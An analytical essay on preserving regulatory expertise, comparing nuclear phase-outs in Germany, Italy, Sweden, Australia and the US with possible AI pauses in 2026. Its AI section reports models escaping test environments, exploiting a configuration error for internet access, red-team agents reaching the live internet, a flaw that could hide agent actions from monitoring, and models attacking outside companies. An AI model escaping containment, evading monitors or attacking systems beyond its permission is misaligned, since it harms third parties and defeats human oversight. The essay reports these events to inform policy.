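A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each German nuclear plant could produce. In 2010 the government gave the plants more time, but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident. On 6 August 2011 eight reactors lost the right to generate power, and the other nine received closing dates, the last at the end of 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, parliament let the final three run until 15 April 2023. All the closed plants now have decommissioning licences, and Brokdorf received the last one in October 2024, according to *Country Report Germany* (Stahl, 2025).

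German officials therefore had years to plan for the closures. A country that closed its plants suddenly might find it harder to keep a competent regulator.

The closures left the regulators with plenty of work. The environment ministry (BMUKN) counts 33 reactors in decommissioning, including experimental ones, in its *Report by the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2025), written for the April 2026 review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Members of this treaty examine one another's safety arrangements every three years. Regulators must also oversee the storage of spent fuel, the construction of a repository for less radioactive waste, and the search for a place to bury the most radioactive waste.

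Six research reactors still run. Four are tiny training reactors, and the largest, near Munich, produces 20 megawatts of heat and supplies neutrons for experiments. That reactor started up in 2004, two years after the phase-out law, according to BMUV's *ARM IRRS Follow-up Mission Germany 2023* (2023), a self-assessment by the same ministry under an earlier name. A uranium enrichment plant and a fuel factory also still operate, because the phase-out covers only electricity generation.

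Germany also wants to judge the safety of reactors across its borders, where its inspectors have no authority. It has agreements to exchange information with eight of its nine neighbours, but it still needs people who can tell whether a foreign operator's explanation makes sense.

### Planning for the loss of experts

The government was slow to make a national plan for keeping nuclear expertise. From 15 May 2019 to 14 May 2020, a project team at the environment ministry studied which skills and staff the country would need. Its members came from the ministry, the federal offices for waste safety and radiation protection, and the two state companies that store and dispose of waste. They consulted state regulators, plant operators and independent experts. The Federal Environment Ministry's *Strategy for Competence Building and the Development of Future Talent* reports that most of their findings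 were used in a national strategy, which the cabinet adopted on 26 August 2020.

The strategy covers teaching, research, training, careers, international work and preserving knowledge, and each ministry carries out its own part. The environment ministry funds doctoral posts and research groups for young scientists, and in 2023 it set up two networks to coordinate training. Regulators and their expert advisers share an online portal that preserves more than 130,000 documents. To pass on knowledge that isn't written down, federal officials interview colleagues who are about to retire and try to appoint successors early enough for a proper handover.

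These measures are sensible, but the ministry's study was a forecast of needs and did not test whether inspectors were making worse decisions. The training network is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show whether the effort worked.

### Fewer people, but also less work

BMUKN reports that about 40 people in its main nuclear safety directorate work on obligations under the convention, 25 of them with a scientific or technical background. The federal waste office has about 35 more. The states do most of the licensing and inspection, and they rely heavily on outside experts, mainly from technical inspection associations (TÜVs). These experts are at the plants almost permanently and do their own safety calculations, preferably with different software from the operator's.

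Supervising one plant takes 30 to 40 people a year, including outside experts. At that rate, the 17 plants that had operating rights in early 2011 would have needed 510 to 680 people. In September 2024, only six plants still had fuel in their cooling pools, and they would have needed 180 to 240. This rough comparison leaves out the plants that no longer hold fuel, which also need supervision, but it shows why a smaller workforce is not in itself evidence of weaker oversight.

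The quality of recruits is a greater concern. BMUKN reports in one passage that it can "often" fill posts only with people who lack relevant nuclear knowledge, and in another that this happens "in some cases". The ministry assumes that new staff need three years to become fully trained. A weapons designer needs ten, so a regulator should be able to recover from a recruitment gap more quickly, as long as someone is left to train new staff.

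The ministry also says that federal authorities have so far largely made up for the experience they lost to retirement, and IAEA reviewers reported nearly the same in 2019. This is encouraging, but it is mainly the authorities' assessment of themselves, and neither account explains how anyone measured the lost experience or its replacement.

### What the foreign reviewers found

In April 2019, 17 senior regulators from 16 countries spent two weeks comparing the German system with IAEA standards. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Germany* (2019) concludes that the authorities generally had enough qualified staff. Federal staffing was growing, partly because of the new waste office, and governments had always provided the resources regulators requested.

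The reviewers found a shortage of engineers at the federal ministry and the waste office, where most staff had studied law or natural sciences. Officials said private companies paid more and federal work was too abstract to attract many engineers. State regulators had enough engineers because they could offer practical work at the plants. That advantage may shrink as the plants disappear, although dismantling them is also practical work.

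The reviewers returned in October 2023, six months after the last shutdown. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission* (2023) reports that they closed all six recommendations from the first visit and 23 of the 25 suggestions. One of the closed suggestions concerned the shortage of engineers. Since December 2020 the law had required the authorities to have adequate staff and money, and the ministry had hired "some more" engineers. The ministry's evidence included recruitment statistics and a recent job advertisement. The reviewers accepted this as progress but said finding engineers was still a continuous challenge.

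Most of the weaknesses the reviewers found concerned new tasks rather than forgotten ones. In 2019 they recommended updating safety assessments regularly during dismantling, and in 2023 they added two suggestions on overseeing decommissioning. They had also recommended a fuller inspection programme for the large research reactor near Munich, but the phase-out is unlikely to explain this gap because several German power reactors were still running at the time.

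The host government requests such a review and prepares a self-assessment, and the visitors check laws, procedures and staffing and talk to officials. They do not test how many errors inspectors can find in a safety analysis that has had errors planted in it. A government could run that test with new and retired inspectors, but none appears to have published one.

After the phase-out, German regulators also had trouble turning technical standards written for operating plants into regulations for dismantling and for research reactors. The environment ministry (BMUKN) reports that two pilot projects proved so complex and slow that the work could not be finished by 2027 as planned. The regulators now intend to revise the standards or write notes on how to apply them. A shortage of experts may have contributed, but the ministry attributes the problem to the difficulty of the task.

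The German record contains warnings, recruitment problems and a delayed set of rules, but no known case in which inspectors missed a hazard because the phase-out had reduced their expertise. This does not prove that no expertise has been lost. Reactors without fuel are much less dangerous than running ones, so poor judgement would cause fewer accidents and be harder to notice.

### A small test in 2022

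The extension of late 2022 was a closer test of whether the regulators could still approve running a reactor. They had to decide within months whether the last three plants could safely run for another three and a half months. A German plant normally had a full safety review every ten years, but the law excused plants that were about to close, so these three had last had one in 2009. The ministry's advisory commission on reactor safety found no safety objection and made five organisational recommendations.

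The regulators could approve a short extension because they had supervised the plants continuously for decades. The ministry says a full safety review would have been impossible in the time available. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of whether its staff could judge a new design, or an old plant after years of closure. But a phase-out can give regulators less practice at full reviews even before any reactor closes, since no one carried one out on these three plants in their last 13 years of operation.

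### What the industry says

In *Preserving and developing Germany's nuclear expertise*, Ralf Güldner (2017), president of the German Atomic Forum, an industry lobby, warned that the country was already losing expertise. He complained that universities were leaving nuclear professorships vacant and that whole institutes were abandoning subjects other than waste and dismantling. He gave no figures, and he had reason to emphasise the danger because he wanted a new national centre for nuclear safety and opposed limits on nuclear exports.

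The forum's successor, KernD, has since emphasised how much expertise survived. Its *Expertise in nuclear technology* lists companies in Germany that dismantle plants, make fuel, and supply pumps and control systems for reactors abroad. KernD too has an interest in emphasising this, since it promotes its members to foreign customers and asks the government for help with exports.

Both accounts may be largely true, because Güldner was mainly describing universities and KernD is describing companies. But company engineers help a regulator only if it can hire or consult them, and the companies compete with it for the same people. KernD itself regards waste as the long-term problem. It expects dismantling to end by about 2040, while work on the most radioactive waste may continue well into the next century, long after everyone who operated a German power reactor will have retired.

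### How much of this is due to the phase-out

Many German regulators would have retired in these years even without the phase-out, though it affects who replaces them. Low pay also deterred engineers, and would have done so even if the reactors had stayed open. Budget cuts explain little at the federal level, where staff numbers were rising in 2019.

Weak demand for nuclear careers is harder to separate from the phase-out, because students are less attracted to an industry that their country has said it will end. But demand can collapse without a phase-out. American universities awarded far fewer nuclear engineering degrees in the late 1990s than they had 20 years earlier, although more reactors were running. The NRC has also lost many staff since 2010 while supervising a large working industry.

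The phase-out's clearest effect is on the states' outside experts, whose organisations told the IAEA team in 2019 that they expected to shrink substantially as the plants closed. GRS, the federal government's main expert organisation, did not expect to shrink, partly because Germany wanted to keep the ability to judge its neighbours' reactors. If these forecasts were right, Germany will lose more knowledge of particular plants than general knowledge of reactor safety. Knowledge of a plant matters less once the plant is gone, but general knowledge may also decline if nobody uses it on a real plant.

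A better test would compare Germany with countries that have similar pay and similarly old staff but kept their reactors. If German regulators had more trouble filling posts, the phase-out would be the likely reason. Without such a comparison, the evidence shows at most that the phase-out made an existing recruitment problem worse.

### Italy: a new regulator that never reviewed a reactor

Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl accident, and the last two plants closed for good in 1990. Inspectors still had to supervise old plants, fuel and waste, but successive governments moved the inspectors from one agency to another. Italy had not chosen a site for a national waste repository by 2025, which has more to do with local opposition and politics than with the inspectors' skill.

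In 2009 the Italian government decided to build reactors again, and parliament created a new nuclear safety agency. The law provided for the agency to draw staff from the existing inspectorate and the national energy research agency. Umberto Veronesi, a cancer specialist and former health minister, became its president. The agency was still being set up when voters rejected nuclear power again in June 2011, after Fukushima. The government abolished the agency that December. The present inspectorate began work in 2018. In 2025 the cabinet approved a bill that would allow new reactors and create another safety authority.

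European law required Italy to have an independent regulator, and the old inspectorate was part of a general environmental institute, so the creation of new regulators doesn't by itself show that the old ones had lost their expertise. The 2009 agency never reviewed an application, so nobody knows whether it could have. Italy supplied one of the reviewers who examined Germany in 2019, so it still had at least one respected specialist nearly 30 years after its last plant closed, though licensing a reactor takes far more than one.

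### Sweden: a phase-out that stopped halfway

After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament decided to close all the country's reactors by 2010. From 1987 the law prohibited anyone from drawing up plans or calculating costs for a new reactor in the country, a rule that critics called the ban on thinking. Parliament repealed it in 2006 and voted in 2010 to allow new reactors at existing sites.

By then Sweden had closed only the two reactors at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005. Owners closed four more between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the reactors were losing money. Six still run, so Swedish inspectors have always had operating plants to learn from. The regulator has also reviewed an unusual plan to bury spent fuel in copper canisters 500 metres underground. It recommended approval in 2018, after nearly seven years of review, and the government agreed in 2022.

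Sweden's experience shows that a regulator can stay competent after a country announces a nuclear phase-out, if most of the plants keep running. It is little guide to what happens after the last plant closes. Sweden's two newest power reactors both entered service in 1985, so few of its current officials can have licensed one from the start. The gap in new construction has outlasted the phase-out policy because Sweden already had enough electricity and nobody wanted to build.

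### Australia: a regulator without a nuclear industry

Australia has never had a nuclear power plant, and federal law prohibits one, but it has had a nuclear regulator since 1999. The regulator licensed the construction of a 20-megawatt research reactor in Sydney in 2002 and its operation in 2006. An Argentine company designed the reactor, and the regulator also drew on an IAEA review of the safety analysis.

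The regulator's first serious problem came in July 2007, when the operator found that fuel plates had slipped out of position and shut the reactor down. The regulator had to assess a modified fuel design before it allowed a restart in May 2008. This suggests that a small authority can license and supervise a reactor in a country with no nuclear power industry, if it can get help from abroad.

The Sydney reactor produces about one two-hundredth as much heat as a large power reactor, so licensing it is poor evidence that the same staff could assess a power plant. Australia's parliament created a separate regulator in 2024 for the nuclear-powered submarines that the country plans to acquire.

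### The American construction gap

The United States never decided to abandon nuclear power, but its regulator approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Companies finished plants they had already started, and about 100 reactors kept running. This period therefore shows what happens when a country stops starting new reactors but keeps operating the ones it has.

In 2006 the NRC set up an office for new reactors and hired hundreds of people. It received the application for two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia in March 2008 and licensed them in February 2012. Soon after, its inspectors found that steel reinforcing bars for the foundation did not match the approved design, and the builders had to resolve this before pouring the concrete. So the NRC could still review a new design and catch a construction error after a gap of more than 30 years.

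The builders did much worse. The two reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Two reactors of the same type in South Carolina cost about $9 billion before their owners abandoned them in 2017. Suppliers were out of practice at working to nuclear standards, and few managers had run such a project. But the builders also started before the detailed design was complete, which would have caused trouble even for an experienced team, so the gap in reactor construction cannot explain the whole overrun.

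### The three tasks compared

| Country | Supervising what remains | Detecting hidden work | Licensing a start or restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Adequate, according to two IAEA reviews | Untested, and mainly a job for international inspectors | Untested apart from a short extension in 2022 |
| Italy | Continues, after repeated reorganisation | The same | Untested, because the 2009 agency reviewed nothing |
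| Sweden | Strong, with six reactors running | The same | Proven for a waste repository, but not recently for a power reactor |
| Australia | Adequate on a small scale | The same | Proven for a research reactor, with foreign help |
| United States | Experienced, with some serious lapses | Untested at home, where the government has its own weapons programme | Proven in 2012, after heavy recruitment |

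The national safety regulators in this table provide almost no evidence about detecting hidden work, because in Germany, Italy, Sweden and Australia that is mainly the job of IAEA inspectors, joined by European Union inspectors in the first three. A country that closes its reactors can still rely on these inspectors, who keep learning at plants elsewhere. If every country closed its reactors at once, the inspectors would lose that practice too.

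Lost experience would probably matter most in licensing, which is also where Germany and Italy provide the least evidence. The NRC took about six years from setting up its new office to issuing its first construction licence, and Australia's regulator took seven from its founding to issuing the reactor's operating licence. Both had advantages that Germany will lack in 2040. The United States had about 100 running reactors, and Australia was licensing a small reactor with help from countries that had built larger ones. A German government that wanted new power reactors would have to change the law, then hire or borrow people who had assessed one. It should probably allow at least as long as the American and Australian regulators took.

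## What a pause or withdrawal would do to the oversight of AI

German regulators can still learn from reactors in neighbouring countries. After a halt, AI regulators might be able to learn from AI systems elsewhere, depending on who else had stopped. People who argue about a pause often have different groups of participants in mind.

| Who stops | Who keeps working | What they still learn | Regulatory task most at risk |
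|---|---|---|---|
| One cautious company | Its rivals | How to build and control stronger models | None seriously, though regulators may lose an open partner |
| One country | Developers elsewhere | How to build and control stronger models | Judging foreign work, and licensing a restart |
| All developers, but only for larger models | Nearly everyone, on existing models | How those models behave, and how to use them better | Licensing a restart |
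| All AI research | Companies that run existing models, and their regulators | Faults that appear in use | Detecting hidden work, and licensing a restart |

### Who would still be learning

If one company stops, most of its experience stays in the industry. Leading researchers often change employers, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) compares frontier AI to a single, tightly connected ecosystem. Studies reviewed in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that firms gain technical know-how by hiring engineers from employers that have it. Some staff at the company that stopped would probably take their skills to a rival, where a regulator could still hire or question them.

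The company would also give up some influence over its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading developer can get its rivals to adopt safer practices, partly because they all compete for the same recruits. He concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can also do this to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds to this concession by doubting that racing for first place is worth it, because he considers Anthropic's standards far too low.

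If the United States stopped alone, the main question would be how much of its lead over China it would lose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. They also buy training data later at lower prices and use techniques that American companies have already proved. ChinaTalk concludes that an American slowdown would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, since Chinese developers would have less to copy.

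These figures are rough because evidence on distillation is scarce, and they describe a slowdown, not a complete stop. If American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers might match the existing American models within about a year and then lead. American officials would still understand the models in use at home and could study Chinese models whose weights are public. They would need permission to study other foreign models, and even Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly lost such permission for 17 days in September 2026. They would also have fewer people at home with the recent experience to explain a report about a secret project abroad.

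A worldwide halt to larger training runs would let evaluators study the same models for years, whereas the voluntary American scheme gives them at most 30 days before a release. But when the halt ended, regulators would have to judge a model larger than any they had seen. Such a halt is also hard to arrange. According to a commentary from Fudan University, Anthropic argued in 2026 that well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification.

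If all AI research stopped, evaluators might find a fault in an existing model, but nobody could lawfully develop a remedy. Inspectors would also have no lawful training runs to study to learn what a hidden one looks like. Muhammad Amir observes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that few credible people want to freeze all AI forever.

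### What the papers and code leave out

Papers, code and weights would survive any of these halts. A finished model keeps working after everyone who trained it has left, and anyone with a copy can run it. In this respect AI differs from Fogbank, a warhead material that the United States lost the knowledge to make. An old model could even help newcomers learn the work.

Training a new frontier model takes more than the published method. A run on tens of thousands of chips can fail in ways that never appear on a few hundred. Engineers then have to work out whether a bad reading comes from a broken chip, flawed data or a mistake in the design.

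There is little research on this kind of skill in AI, and most of it is theoretical. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that published texts leave this skill out. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that Collins and Thorne think scientists learn which papers to take seriously by talking within small, closed groups of experts. If they are right, a regulator who reads everything published may still not know which results matter. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the network of people behind frontier models as small and dense, and traces nearly every significant model through OpenAI, which had recruited heavily from Google Brain.

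The safety researcher Buck estimates in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that a job at a frontier developer would help him about as much as seeing all semi-public information 2.5 months early. Staff he asked gave a similar median answer. The estimate is informal, and most officials are probably further behind, since Buck talks to company researchers all the time. He also thinks insiders' most important knowledge is about how companies train models to behave well and what goes wrong in that training. A regulator would need that knowledge to judge a safety case.

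The figure covers information but not skill. As a commenter on Buck's post argues, someone who could read every internal result would still learn less than someone who ran their own experiments.

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly people lose the skill of carrying out large training runs. The speed probably depends on who stops. If one company or country stops, its people fall behind because everyone else keeps changing the methods. If research halts worldwide, the methods stay the same, and skill is lost as people forget and retire, as happened among weapons designers. Engineers who return after two years might then be out of practice but still know the current methods.

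### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The pauses of 2026 offer some evidence, though all of them were short.

| Developer | What it stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from August | Part of its training, and its largest planned run | About two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Safety work, with more resources |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and most other internal use of its strongest models | 11 days | Tests of its own defences |
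| Anthropic, in the summer | Some training of unreleased models, and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training | Sale of released models |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects and product releases |

OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. It spent the second pause trying to break its own defences. Teams of AI agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). Some of the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached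 the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, after repairs.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company used its strongest models for these tests. A halt on all use of the models would therefore have prevented the work that made it safer to restart. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found problems in existing systems, including a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

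Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had good reason to halt external cyber evaluations, since its models had attacked outside companies during such tests. But the evaluations also showed how well a model could attack. Suspending them reduced the danger from testing but not from the models themselves, and Anthropic presumably learned less about models that customers were still using.

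In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, until at least January. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve the model's behavior. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research will make up for part of the lost time, and that the company will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January.

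Outsiders cannot confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". *Same Song* accepts that something in the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company was just between training runs and would have used its chips for later stages anyway.

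Even taken at face value, the delay may slow AI very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that in his group's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

OpenAI has said that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). But none of these pauses tested whether expertise survives a halt, because the staff kept their jobs and went on working with much the same systems, and because skills took years to fade even in the weapons laboratories.

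The American government imposed a different kind of halt in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Anthropic noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had worried the government. The order left the company's researchers, weights and training methods in place, so it posed little threat to developers' expertise. It may have done more harm to outside researchers, who couldn't examine the disabled models.

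The case is evidence that withdrawing one company's product does little to limit a capability its competitors also have. Amir takes it as evidence that knowledge cannot be uninvented once it has spread, which is a broader claim than the case supports.

### Two objections from 2023

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would make AI more dangerous by cutting off feedback. Her reasoning went roughly as follows:

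1. Nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so safety researchers have to build something, watch it fail and correct it.
2. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already control fairly well.
3. Before large language models existed, safety research was mostly theoretical, and much of it turned out to be wrong or irrelevant.
4. A pause would therefore bring back speculation that nobody could test.

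The events of 2026 support her first point. AI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, and studying GPT-4 would not have revealed how they did it. But the same events undermine her confidence that safety was keeping up. They also weaken the case against pausing now, because during a pause researchers could still study today's models and their unexplained failures. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that risk prevention can catch up. The flaws that OpenAI and its outside reviewers found suggest that prevention is well behind.

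Supporters and opponents of a pause differ partly over how long this work would last. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Belrose's objection is weak against a pause of a year or two. It would be stronger if researchers ran out of useful questions about old models, or if dangers appeared only in larger ones.

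She also warned that progress would jump when a pause ended. Between 2006 and 2021 the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. The methods improve too: one estimate for image recognition found that the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months. If both trends continued, the same money would buy a training run larger in effect by a factor of

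*2^(t/2.5) × 2^(t/0.75)*

after a halt of *t* years.

| Length of halt | Cheaper chips alone | Better methods alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 6.3 times | 11 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 102 times | 406 times |

If governments stopped all AI research but not chip development, only the growth from cheaper chips would remain. If they halted only larger models, work on methods would continue, so the jump could be much bigger. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because developers need large runs to find out which methods work at scale. The estimate for image recognition is also very uncertain. Still, a regulator could face a first application far beyond anything it had examined. The regulator could reduce the jump by raising the permitted size in steps. Belrose accepted that a gradual release would help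 but doubted that politicians would manage one.

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, worried that a temporary halt would never end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could ban AI outright, extend a temporary pause, or set requirements that nobody can meet. He thought they would extend a pause by default, because no known method can prove that a model is not hiding its intentions.

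His example of an extended halt, Germany's three-month moratorium of 2011, is imperfect because the moratorium returned Germany to the phase-out it had adopted in 2002. The American suspension of gain-of-function research in 2025 is better evidence for him, since many projects were still on hold more than a year later.

AI pauses, by contrast, have not lasted so far. OpenAI resumed within weeks. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November, so the June order did not become a lasting ban on its new models either. But companies lose money while they wait and a government agency does not, so short company pauses are weak evidence of how a legal halt would end. Anthropic will set a small precedent in January, when it has to decide whether its own safeguards are good enough.

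Barnett also argued that a long halt would become harder to police. The price of computing has fallen by half every two to three years. If a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years. Inspectors would then have to find smaller and cheaper hidden projects, and they would have fewer experienced people to help them.

### When AI systems do the research

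The claim that a pause erodes expertise assumes that people would otherwise keep learning, which is less certain when AI systems do more of the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine does more, yet must still take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents and cites studies in which sustained use of AI weakened analytical thinking and the ability to notice abnormalities. Experts also relied too much on AI, especially for tasks slightly outside their field.

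The same could happen inside AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that researchers could lose the detailed understanding of code and systems they need to spot errors, and that companies might employ fewer researchers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) predicts that AI will write more than reviewers can handle long before its work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Junior staff may be affected first. A study by Shen and Tamkin, cited in *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, found that people who depended on coding assistants understood the underlying concepts less well.

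Some evidence points the other way. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can work out unspoken rules from what experts do and pass them on to novices. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) adds that software developers who write down their standards for an AI agent also leave a record for the next human developer.

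These methods can make some tacit knowledge explicit. They help less with supervision, because a regulator who learns from a model what to look for depends on the model being right. *Agentic AI Scientists* argues that people must keep enough tacit knowledge to judge an unexpected result for themselves. If automated research erodes that knowledge, human expertise could decline faster without a pause than with one.

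### Ways to keep people in practice

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) concludes that human oversight requires deliberate investment in training and maintaining skills. Several existing proposals could support both during a halt.

The simplest way to preserve oversight is to keep developers' staff working on the safety of existing models, as Anthropic has begun to do. This keeps experienced people close to current systems, as the weapons laboratories' work did after nuclear testing ended, and should help with supervision. After several years, however, they would know a great deal about old models but might have little recent practice in training new ones.

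Waiting periods slow development without stopping it. Anthropic is trying a rule that for 14 days after it finishes training a new frontier model, it will not use the model to make future models more capable, although it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law that sets the period at 60 to 90 days. Human researchers would have that time to study the model before it helped build its successor. Lifland's group estimates that the 60-to-90-day period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day period by about two weeks if developers kept it up throughout. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Critics at Tech Trenches object that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety, so an embedded evaluator would need to see how the company uses the model.

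People who don't work for a developer could gain experience on public research computers. The United States began a pilot program, the National AI Research Resource, in 2024, though academics get far less computing power than a frontier company uses. During a halt, officials and academics could use a larger facility to repeat a past training run from start to finish. *Agentic AI Scientists* similarly recommends that students reproduce known results even when a model can predict them. Repeating an old run would give regulators practice with real failures without creating a more capable model. It would be expensive and would teach older methods. Those running it would also have to declare it to inspectors, who might otherwise mistake it for a violation.

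Regulators and companies could also reserve some work for people. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes giving junior staff some tasks to do without AI, even though the results will be worse at first. Another option is to show them the AI's answer only after they have tried the problem. The paper notes that nobody has tested whether such restrictions build skill in work where feedback is slow and ambiguous, as it is when judging whether a frontier model is safe.

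The most ambitious design is AI 2040's *Plan A*, under which companies in several countries would keep training models and make their research public, moving towards superintelligence slowly and together. Engineers would stay in practice, and regulators would see each increase in capability before the next. With more companies at the frontier, regulators would also have a larger pool of experienced people to hire from. Publication would reveal how developers train their models to behave, which Buck considers the most important thing insiders know. But officials who only read the research would still lack the experience of doing it, so Plan A would work better if public institutions had enough computing power to run their own experiments.
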